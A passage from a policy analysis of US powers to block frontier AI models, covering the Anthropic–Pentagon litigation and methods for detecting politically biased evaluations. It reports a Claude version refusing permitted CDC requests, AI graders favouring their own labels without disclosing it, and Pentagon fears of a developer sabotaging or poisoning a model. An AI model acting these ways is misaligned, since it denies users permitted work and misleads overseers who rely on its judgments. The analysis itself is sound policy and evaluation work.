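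Some critics would rather give no one the power to stop a model and rely on voluntary testing instead. Customers, insurers and investors would decide what to do with any results that became public. Developers influence voluntary testing mainly by controlling access, since they can refuse a tester that embarrassed them last time.

Free-market critics argue that the power to block AI models does more harm than good. Their case includes Turner Loesel's warning about political conditions on approval. They also argue that a mistaken block affects everyone who could have used the model, including people who use it to find and repair software flaws. The tests may also be too weak to justify blocking a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure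 what assessors want to measure.

The free-speech objection is that a model produces text and images, so an official who can stop its release can stop lawful expression before anyone sees it. Developers might then train their models to avoid offending the government, much as ABC changed its programs while the FCC reviewed its licenses. The Great American AI Act responds to this concern by ordering a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content. But the Commerce Department would carry out the study, and a study would not stop an official from applying that pressure.

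*Slaughter* strengthens both objections. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that Congress had given agencies large legislative and judicial powers as well as executive ones, and that the president now controls them all. The president would also control a power to block AI models, whichever federal agency Congress gave it to.

Critics also suspect the motives of companies that support regulation. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Dario Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". The charge is plausible because a large company can afford tests and lawyers more easily than a new rival can, and may help to write the standards. It applies less well to the FRONTIER Act, which would require only the largest developers to hire an IVO. But the bill's emergency orders could reach any developer that trains a model above the bill's computing limit,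 and an IVO that earned most of its income from two or three companies could come to share their view of the risks. Anthropic has also been subject to a blocking power itself, and lost 18 days of sales of its best public model.

### What voluntary testing leaves open

Voluntary testing works only while developers cooperate. If government testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer could disagree and publish the weights anyway. The testers could warn the public, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Lawsuits and market pressure would come too late for anyone harmed by the pathogen.

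American officials also restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June without a blocking law, so no rules required them to publish a finding or give the developer time to fix the problem. Critics are right that officials could abuse a legal power to block models, but the choice is partly whether to set rules for a power that officials already use.

The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem before issuing a provisional order, or to explain in writing why the danger was too close to allow this. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply in June. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders.

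Those rules have a large gap at the start. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing the written finding or any technical assessment, and would not have to publish it. The order could last 45 days. The June episode took 18 days from the directive to the withdrawal, so a similar episode could begin and end without the public seeing the government's reasons. Requiring the secretary to publish at least a short, redacted statement within a few days would narrow this gap.

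The bill would do less about informal pressure. It makes any other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable and lets the developer sue. But when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, there is no restriction to enforce, and a company that needs the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue over a request it accepted. A law could instead require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model, with the reason and the requester's name, and to send the record to Congress.

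## What can courts do about a politically motivated finding?

A developer that thinks a finding was political can ask a federal court to overturn it. The judge will ask whether the agency stayed within the law, considered the evidence, gave its real reasons and respected the company's right to speak, but usually won't decide whether the model is dangerous.

### What a company would have to prove

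Many challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, lists the usual ways to show this. The agency may have relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or given an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expert judgment. A company challenging a finding on these grounds does not have to prove a bad motive. If a law told an evaluation body to judge only hacking ability, and the body marked a model down for its views on immigration, the published report alone might prove that the finding was arbitrary.

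Pretext is harder to prove, because the company must show the stated reason was not the real one. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question much earlier and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived, although it accepted that asking about citizenship could have been reasonable.

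A court could reject a finding about an AI model in the same way, even if an honest official might have reached it. But officials are allowed to start with a preference, and in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) the Supreme Court said its census ruling had depended on an accumulation of unusual circumstances. A challenger who wins may also gain little, since the agency can often make the same decision again if it gives a genuine reason.

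To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

Officials can also punish a speaker by pressuring third parties. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it after a school shooting, and had offered one insurer leniency on other violations if it complied. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish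 or suppress speech. Officials may still criticize and persuade. An AI developer could bring a similar claim if an official threatened its cloud provider, customers or a private evaluator.

### Is a model's output protected speech?

Claims of retaliation and coercion both require protected speech. An essay by a company's chief executive is clearly protected, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are.

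The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that a model's output is protected speech, because engineers and users express themselves through a model much as writers and directors do through their work. The main objection is that nobody chose the particular words, and the developer often could not have predicted them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a Character.AI companion chatbot, that the chatbot's output was speech.

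Some officials have already objected to a model's opinions. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI for possible consumer fraud after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey never sued, so no court considered whether the threat was lawful.

Even if AI output is not speech, an agency would still need legal authority and a rational explanation to dictate it, so FIRE goes too far in warning that nothing would stop officials from doing so. A law that barred viewpoint findings would also let a company challenge one without first settling the constitutional question.

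### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

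On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

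The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designation there and in a second court.

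#### The security argument

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract. Michael argued that the military would rely on a "black box" whose maker might disable or alter it during a war. He wrote that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, that its leaders had questioned one military use of Claude, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press.

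The concern about reliability is serious because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will refuse an order. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon also cannot check a model for hidden behavior by reading its code, as it might with ordinary software.

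Anthropic successfully challenged some of Michael's technical claims in the lawsuit. It presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

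### How the courts ruled

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Declines to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Final ruling for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
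| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act by 2 votes to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin issued both San Francisco rulings. In March she called the government's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could seek emergency relief. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

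In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, partly because Michael's memo had cited the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. She also found signs of pretext. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential to national security and is hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a saboteur.

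Lin also ruled that officials had given Anthropic no chance to answer the evidence before acting, and had not seriously considered milder measures, although section 3252 required them to. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the order to contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded presidential power. She did not decide the policy dispute over surveillance and weapons, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues Congress should settle.

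The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing authorized functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

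Much depended on the wording of the 2018 act, which refers to a risk that someone will "manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read the word as requiring no bad intent, so the court considered what Anthropic might do to Claude, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could become a security risk by openly enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

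The two results can coexist because they concern different legal powers. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar its use in defense work. On the day of the September ruling, ABC News reported that Lin's decision was still in effect, so the ban on other agencies and Hegseth's broader order to contractors remained blocked. The Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, and that the case was still open in mid-November.

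### A finding without an evaluation

No evaluation body judged Claude to be a supply-chain risk. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran a different office and was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it. The record contained no test in which Claude had failed or behaved treacherously. The Pentagon had begun checking its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but the government did not claim to have found any.

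The case still shows how a court might treat a disputed AI evaluation. Lin could test the government's story because the Pentagon had produced a dated memo and officials had explained themselves on social media. A more discreet official could have left the press out of the memo. The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that an agency may not need a test result if the law lets it act on a reasonable fear about the future. A statute requiring a signed evaluation before any restriction would at least have forced the Pentagon to check whether Anthropic could reach Claude during an operation.

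### Where courts offer little help

Judges defer to the government more on national security than on most subjects, because officials have expertise and access to intelligence that courts lack. The D.C. Circuit cited the need for "more deference" when it upheld the designation. Lin accepted that she owed deference too, but found no concrete basis for the fear of sabotage. Two courts disagreed this much about the same designation, so a company cannot predict how much deference a judge will give an AI evaluation.

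In the San Francisco case, the government put its entire administrative record on the public docket, so secret evidence was not an obstacle. It would matter more in a challenge to a classified hacking test, because a judge can read classified material in private but the developer's lawyers may not be able to respond to it. Appeals courts have required the government to give an organization the unclassified evidence before labeling the organization a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency. That would not help a developer much if the test questions, scores and threshold were all classified.

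The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, even though it expedited the case. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. Anthropic had told the San Francisco court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller developer might go out of business before winning its case.

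Many companies will not sue a government they depend on for contracts, licenses or early warning of new rules. Anthropic did sue in March, but it complied with the June export-control directive. Trade associations told Lin that other contractors feared similar treatment. An official who makes an example of one company can therefore influence many others, even if that company eventually wins in court.

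Advisory reports are the largest gap in court review of bodies such as CAISI, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows a lawsuit only against a final action with legal consequences. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina criticized the Environmental Protection Agency for committing itself to a conclusion about secondhand smoke before its research had begun. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2002 because the agency's report had no direct legal effect, so the tobacco companies that had sued could not challenge it under the act. A developer could face the same problem if a government body reported that its model was unsafe and customers left. The developer would have a better chance in court if an agency made the report binding, for example by barring purchases of any model with a poor rating.

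### Making the agency go to court first

One option in Anthropic's June framework would reverse the usual order by requiring the agency to sue for a penalty or restriction rather than impose one itself. For cases where a catastrophe seems imminent, a law could allow a provisional restriction that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it, or could fast-track the lawsuit.

This would help with several of the problems above. The agency would have to commit to one explanation from the start, so it could not easily change its explanation later, as the Pentagon did. The company would not need the courage to sue its regulator, because the regulator would have to bring the case. The company could still settle quietly, but only after the agency had decided its evidence was fit to show a judge.

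Federal judges already work under a similar limit. If a judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause.

#### Who pays for delay

Suppose a law gave an agency three days after an emergency order to file its evidence, gave the developer until day 8 to reply, and required a ruling by day 14. The table applies three possible rules to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company offers a model online that can help a novice make a pathogen. In the second, an official invents a danger to punish a company that earns $10 million a day from its model. The 34 days in the first row run from Trump's February order to the end of the seven-day hold on Lin's injunction.

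| Rule | Dangerous release | Baseless order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency blocks the model and the company must sue | Blocked on day 0 | Offline for 34 days, costing $340 million |
| The agency must win in court first | Available for 14 days | Never offline |
| The agency blocks the model, but the order lapses on day 14 unless a judge upholds it | Blocked on day 0 and kept offline | Offline for up to 14 days, costing up to $140 million |

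Under the strict court-first rule, the public remains exposed to a dangerous model while the court decides, and people could die. When an agency can act alone, a baseless order mostly harms the company, but it also harms customers who relied on the model, such as a hospital using it to find security flaws. A lapsing order limits that harm without leaving a known danger online. It seems the best of the three rules for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it cannot help once a developer has published a model's weights.

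Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June, so a 14-day deadline would have returned them at most four days sooner. The rule's greater benefit would have been requiring the Commerce Department to give a judge its reasons within three days. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders would not need a judge's approval.

A dangerous model could come back online because the court was too busy to rule in time, so the law should allow the judge one 14-day extension. The extension would raise the possible loss from a baseless order to $280 million. The law should also bar the agency from issuing a new order on the same evidence. Otherwise, officials could keep a model offline by renewing the restriction every two weeks.

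The standard of proof matters even more. If the judge had to uphold any finding based on a reasonable fear, as the D.C. Circuit did, a hearing would add little protection. Congress could instead require the agency to prove that the model meets the statute's definition of danger, and let the judge appoint an independent technical expert. An agency with strong test results could meet that burden, though a judge who misunderstood the tests might still allow a dangerous model to be released.

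Congress could also require the government to compensate companies for baseless orders. A private party that wins a temporary injunction normally has to post money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt. Compensation would reduce the harm to companies, though it might also make officials hesitate to issue a justified order.

### Did Anthropic already have the protection it asked for?

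Two days after the June directive, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that Anthropic had received exactly what it wanted. Amodei had just called for a government power to block models that a third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, and for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Gyges replied that those measures already exist and "are called 'courts'". In Gyges's view, Amazon had supplied the third-party assessment, the risk was a cyber risk, and Anthropic was free to sue.

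Judge Lin had already stopped most of the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic that spring, 17 days after the company sued. Gyges reasonably observed that the legal system had so far seemed to take Anthropic's side. But the D.C. Circuit later left the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company in force despite Anthropic's claim of retaliation, which weakens that argument.

Existing courts would have offered weaker protection against the June directive. The 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that the directive was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers, but it could not have relied on the Act's ban on arbitrary decisions. It would also have had to bring its case with its models already offline.

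Gyges also wrote that, to Gyges's knowledge, Anthropic had never proposed protections beyond the ordinary law. The framework Anthropic published that month does include some, such as court approval before a remedy takes effect, a ban on the agency acting on its own assessment of risk, and equal treatment of equally capable models. It would also bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, which would exclude Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

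Gyges's criticism is stronger if lawmakers adopt only part of Anthropic's proposal. Because the safeguards are optional, Congress could create the power to block models and leave developers with the courts they have now.

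## How could an outsider tell that a finding was political?

Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's explanation with its conduct because officials had left a dated memo and emails. Most suspicions about an evaluation never reach a judge, so legislators, journalists and rival developers need records they can check without a lawsuit. They also need ways to tell bias from honest disagreement about a model.

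### The records to keep

An evaluation body should make these records as it works, because an official can always write a respectable history afterward.

| Record | Misuse it could expose | What the public can see | What needs a cleared inspector or legislative committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated test plan | Officials changed the method or threshold after seeing scores | The method, the date and the reasoning behind the threshold | Test questions, attack techniques, classified thresholds |
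| All results, including unpublished ones | Officials buried an unwelcome finding | A numbered list of tests, with the model and date, and most scores | Full answers and dangerous results |
| Dissenting staff views | Superiors overruled the testers | Whether anyone disagreed, and a summary without names | The signed originals |
| Contacts with political officials | Someone outside the body asked for a result or a delay | Who made contact, when and on what subject | The messages themselves |
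| Reasons for changes | Officials departed from the plan to help or hurt a company | A written reason for each change | Any intelligence behind it |

The evaluation body should number each test when it begins. Outsiders could then spot a missing report by looking for a number with no result beside it. At present, they cannot tell whether the body suppressed a result or never ran the test.

CAISI kept part of such a record for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It explained why it left two benchmarks out of its cost comparison, one because its scoring did not suit the method and the other because of technical problems with the American comparison model. But its report gives neither the text nor the date of the test plan it says it committed to in advance, so readers cannot check that claim. NIST also updated the page a day after publishing it without explaining the change.

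A record of contacts has to cover requests to evaluators as well as to companies. FIRE has proposed a law, the SMART Act, that would make federal officials disclose their communications about content moderation with online services, including chatbots. The law would expose a request to soften a model's answers about the president, but it would probably miss a call asking government testers to hold back a report.

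#### What a request for records produced

Existing law gives outsiders little help. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the White House's framework for reviewing models, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials planned to give the details only to companies that took part.

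On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited national security, companies' confidential information, and privileges for presidential communications and internal deliberation. A dissenting memo or a message from the White House could fall under the same privileges, so a legislature that wants outsiders to learn of either would have to require disclosure by law.

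The government had to supply an index of what it withheld. In that index, the framework is dated 31 July, but the messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model early begin on 25 June, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the framework's date. They may have been working from a draft, and the dates do not show favoritism, but a congressional committee could use them to decide which weeks to ask about.

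#### Would publication help attackers?

Security officials can reasonably object that a full report would help attackers. Even a bare score could tell a criminal which model to use.

Most of the records in the table can serve their purpose without revealing a test's contents or score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for transparently reporting chemical and biological tests, which are among the most sensitive. If the score itself is dangerous, the body could delay publishing it for a fixed period, say 30 days, while the developer repairs the safeguards. Nobody can repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so inspectors might agree to keep its score secret for longer. The public list should still show that the test took place.

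### Why counting decisions is weak evidence

The obvious way to look for favoritism is to count whose models get restricted. In an invented example, officials judged twelve models and restricted four of the six from companies the government dislikes and one of the six from companies it likes.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this lopsided if officials had picked five of the twelve models without regard to company. Of the 792 ways to choose five models from twelve, 90 include exactly four from disfavored companies and 6 include five. The probability is 96/792, or about 0.12, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

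Restricting one more disfavored model would have lowered the probability to about 0.04, so a single decision could change an analyst's conclusion. The same proportions among 24 models would give about 0.02. But the United States has only about five frontier labs, so an analyst might wait years for 24 comparable decisions.

A very low probability would not prove bias either, because the disfavored companies may have built models that are better at hacking. The analyst also has to decide which companies count as disfavored before looking at the restrictions. Otherwise it is easy to choose groups that fit the restrictions.

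### Grading the same answers again

Blind re-grading avoids the problem that models differ. Suppose officials send the same hazardous requests to two companies' models and grade 400 answers from each. They flag 60 of the first company's answers as dangerous (15 percent) and 32 of the second's (8 percent). The gap is about 3.1 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between samples this large. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the first model may simply be worse.

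Graders who do not know which company each answer came from then apply the same written rule to the same 800 answers, in random order. They flag 36 from the first company and 34 from the second, a difference of a quarter of a standard error. Both groups graded the same answers, so a more dangerous model cannot explain the officials' 24 extra flags. If the threshold were 10 percent, the first company would fail under the officials' grading and pass under the blind grading.

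The gap fell by 6.5 percentage points, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the analyst treats the two gradings as separate samples. Comparing the gradings answer by answer would normally be more precise, and an inspector could read the answers on which the graders disagreed.

This result would show that knowing the source, or something that came with it, affected the marks, but not why. The officials might dislike the company's politics, or they might expect dangerous answers from a company with a record of weak safeguards.

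#### Labels and AI graders

CAISI has used AI models to grade answers, and labels influence these graders too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to choose the best of four answers to a question. One model had written all four, but each was randomly labeled as the work of a different model, so a fair grader would have chosen each label 25 percent of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and answers labeled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in 26 percent. OpenAI's agent favored its own company's label on a set of general questions but not on the proofs.

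Neither agent disclosed the influence of the labels in any of its 500 runs. Asking for a "fair, objective assessment" removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it from both. An evaluation body should therefore hide the names from graders instead of asking them to be fair. It should also scramble file names, since *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that file names alone caused a small but persistent bias.

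A label can affect a score even if it names no company. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues told ten AI graders that a selection of story ideas was either their own or another model's. Selections labeled as the grader's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had matched the selections for quality.

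Nationality can have a larger effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings from four models. Average agreement with the statements was above 90 percent when the source was hidden. When the researchers attributed the statements to a person from China, agreement fell for all four models, most sharply for DeepSeek's, where it dropped about 24 percent on international politics.

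In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. The Chinese label lowered their initial trust but did not change how far the chatbot moved their opinions. The study did not test whether the label would affect safety grades, so human graders should still not be told which country a model comes from.

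#### When removing the name is not enough

An AI grader can often recognize a model by its style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other labs, accuracy was at most 35 percent, and graders usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. A grader biased against one lab could therefore penalize another lab's model for writing in a similar style.

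Researchers disagree about whether AI graders still favor their own models when names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight AI graders of medical answers favored their own by an average of 1.24 places in a ranking of eight, and that revealing the names slightly reduced this preference. Chae and colleagues found no such preference after they controlled for quality. The results may differ because Chae and colleagues' graders saw selections from a fixed list, which had no writing style to recognize.

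Rewriting the answers before grading hides some of the style. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a simple word-based classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and 29.0 percent after a change of style, compared with 14 percent for guessing. But a frontier model might still recognize the source, and a paraphrase could drop the one detail that made an answer dangerous. The safest course is to have humans grade a sample and ask them at the end to guess which model wrote each answer, because guesses much better than chance would show that the grading was not blind.

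Re-graders should also write their own worked examples from the published rule. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples skewed toward acceptance raised an AI grader's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. A second grader who used the same examples would probably repeat the error.

### Checking the choice of questions

Re-grading starts from answers officials have already collected, so it cannot reveal whether they chose questions one model was likely to fail, spent longer attacking one company's safeguards than others', or shelved a report.

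Rerunning each political item with the parties or countries swapped can expose some biased questions, such as a test of election deception that covers only one party's supporters. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used a similar design for international conflicts. An AI grader compared pairs of responses and named the country that any inconsistency favored. The main conclusions held when the researchers hid the countries' names and when they added a grader from another model family.

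Graders can agree with one another and still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI graders from different points on the political spectrum, and their agreement was 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning, they gave a left-wing response an average of 50 and a right-wing one −62. But they gave a balanced response 15.5 instead of zero. An evaluator who used these graders to measure bias would need to correct for that offset.

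Swaps have no use in a hacking test, which has no political sides to reverse.

### Repetition by a second body

A second evaluation body can check a hacking test by running it again, but two honest bodies may get different scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model's performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompt. Grading also introduces variation. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a strong AI grader changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when researchers reversed the order of the two answers.

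The second body should therefore work in two stages. It would first repeat the test with the original questions and settings, as CAISI did when it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to rule out setup errors. A large discrepancy at this stage points to a mistake or tampering. The second body would then write new questions about the same danger and choose its own prompts. If the result changes only at this second stage, the original finding depended on the first body's choice of questions or prompts, which that body should have to defend.

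Each body should run the test several times and report the spread, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) recommends for safety evaluations. Without the spread, nobody can tell how large a difference between the two bodies' results would be surprising. The bodies should also use different graders. *When the Judge Changes* found that a majority vote among AI graders did not reliably improve accuracy, because the graders tended to make the same mistakes.

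Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests that matter most. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that claims become less reproducible as their consequences grow, so a claim that a model is safe enough is harder to check than an ordinary benchmark score. Developers have promised little help with replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 percent for its commitments on having third parties replicate evaluations. A law could require developers to keep each tested version available, along with its filters, for as long as a restriction or an appeal lasts.

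### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Someone with a security clearance has to read the material that the public cannot see. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law requires companies to disclose evidence about their safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify it. An inspector with clearance would apply the same principle to the government's own findings.

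Each year the inspector should examine a random sample of tests as well as those that prompt complaints, since an inspector who chose every case could be selective too. The file should also go to the senior members of both parties on a legislative committee. If only the chair received it, a president's allies could withhold a damaging record.

An instruction that nobody wrote down will not appear in the records. The request for informal reporting to the White House, for example, became public because former officials told the Associated Press, whose story PBS News carried. Current staff need a lawful way to report such a request, even when the evidence is classified, and protection from dismissal if they do.

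An evaluator's complaint that a finding was political should not have to go through the officials under suspicion. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within the seven days the law allowed. Congress learned of it because Atkinson told the intelligence committees it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. An evaluator with a similar complaint should be able to take it directly to a cleared committee, and the law should require the inspector to tell that committee about every serious complaint, even if the agency's head objects.
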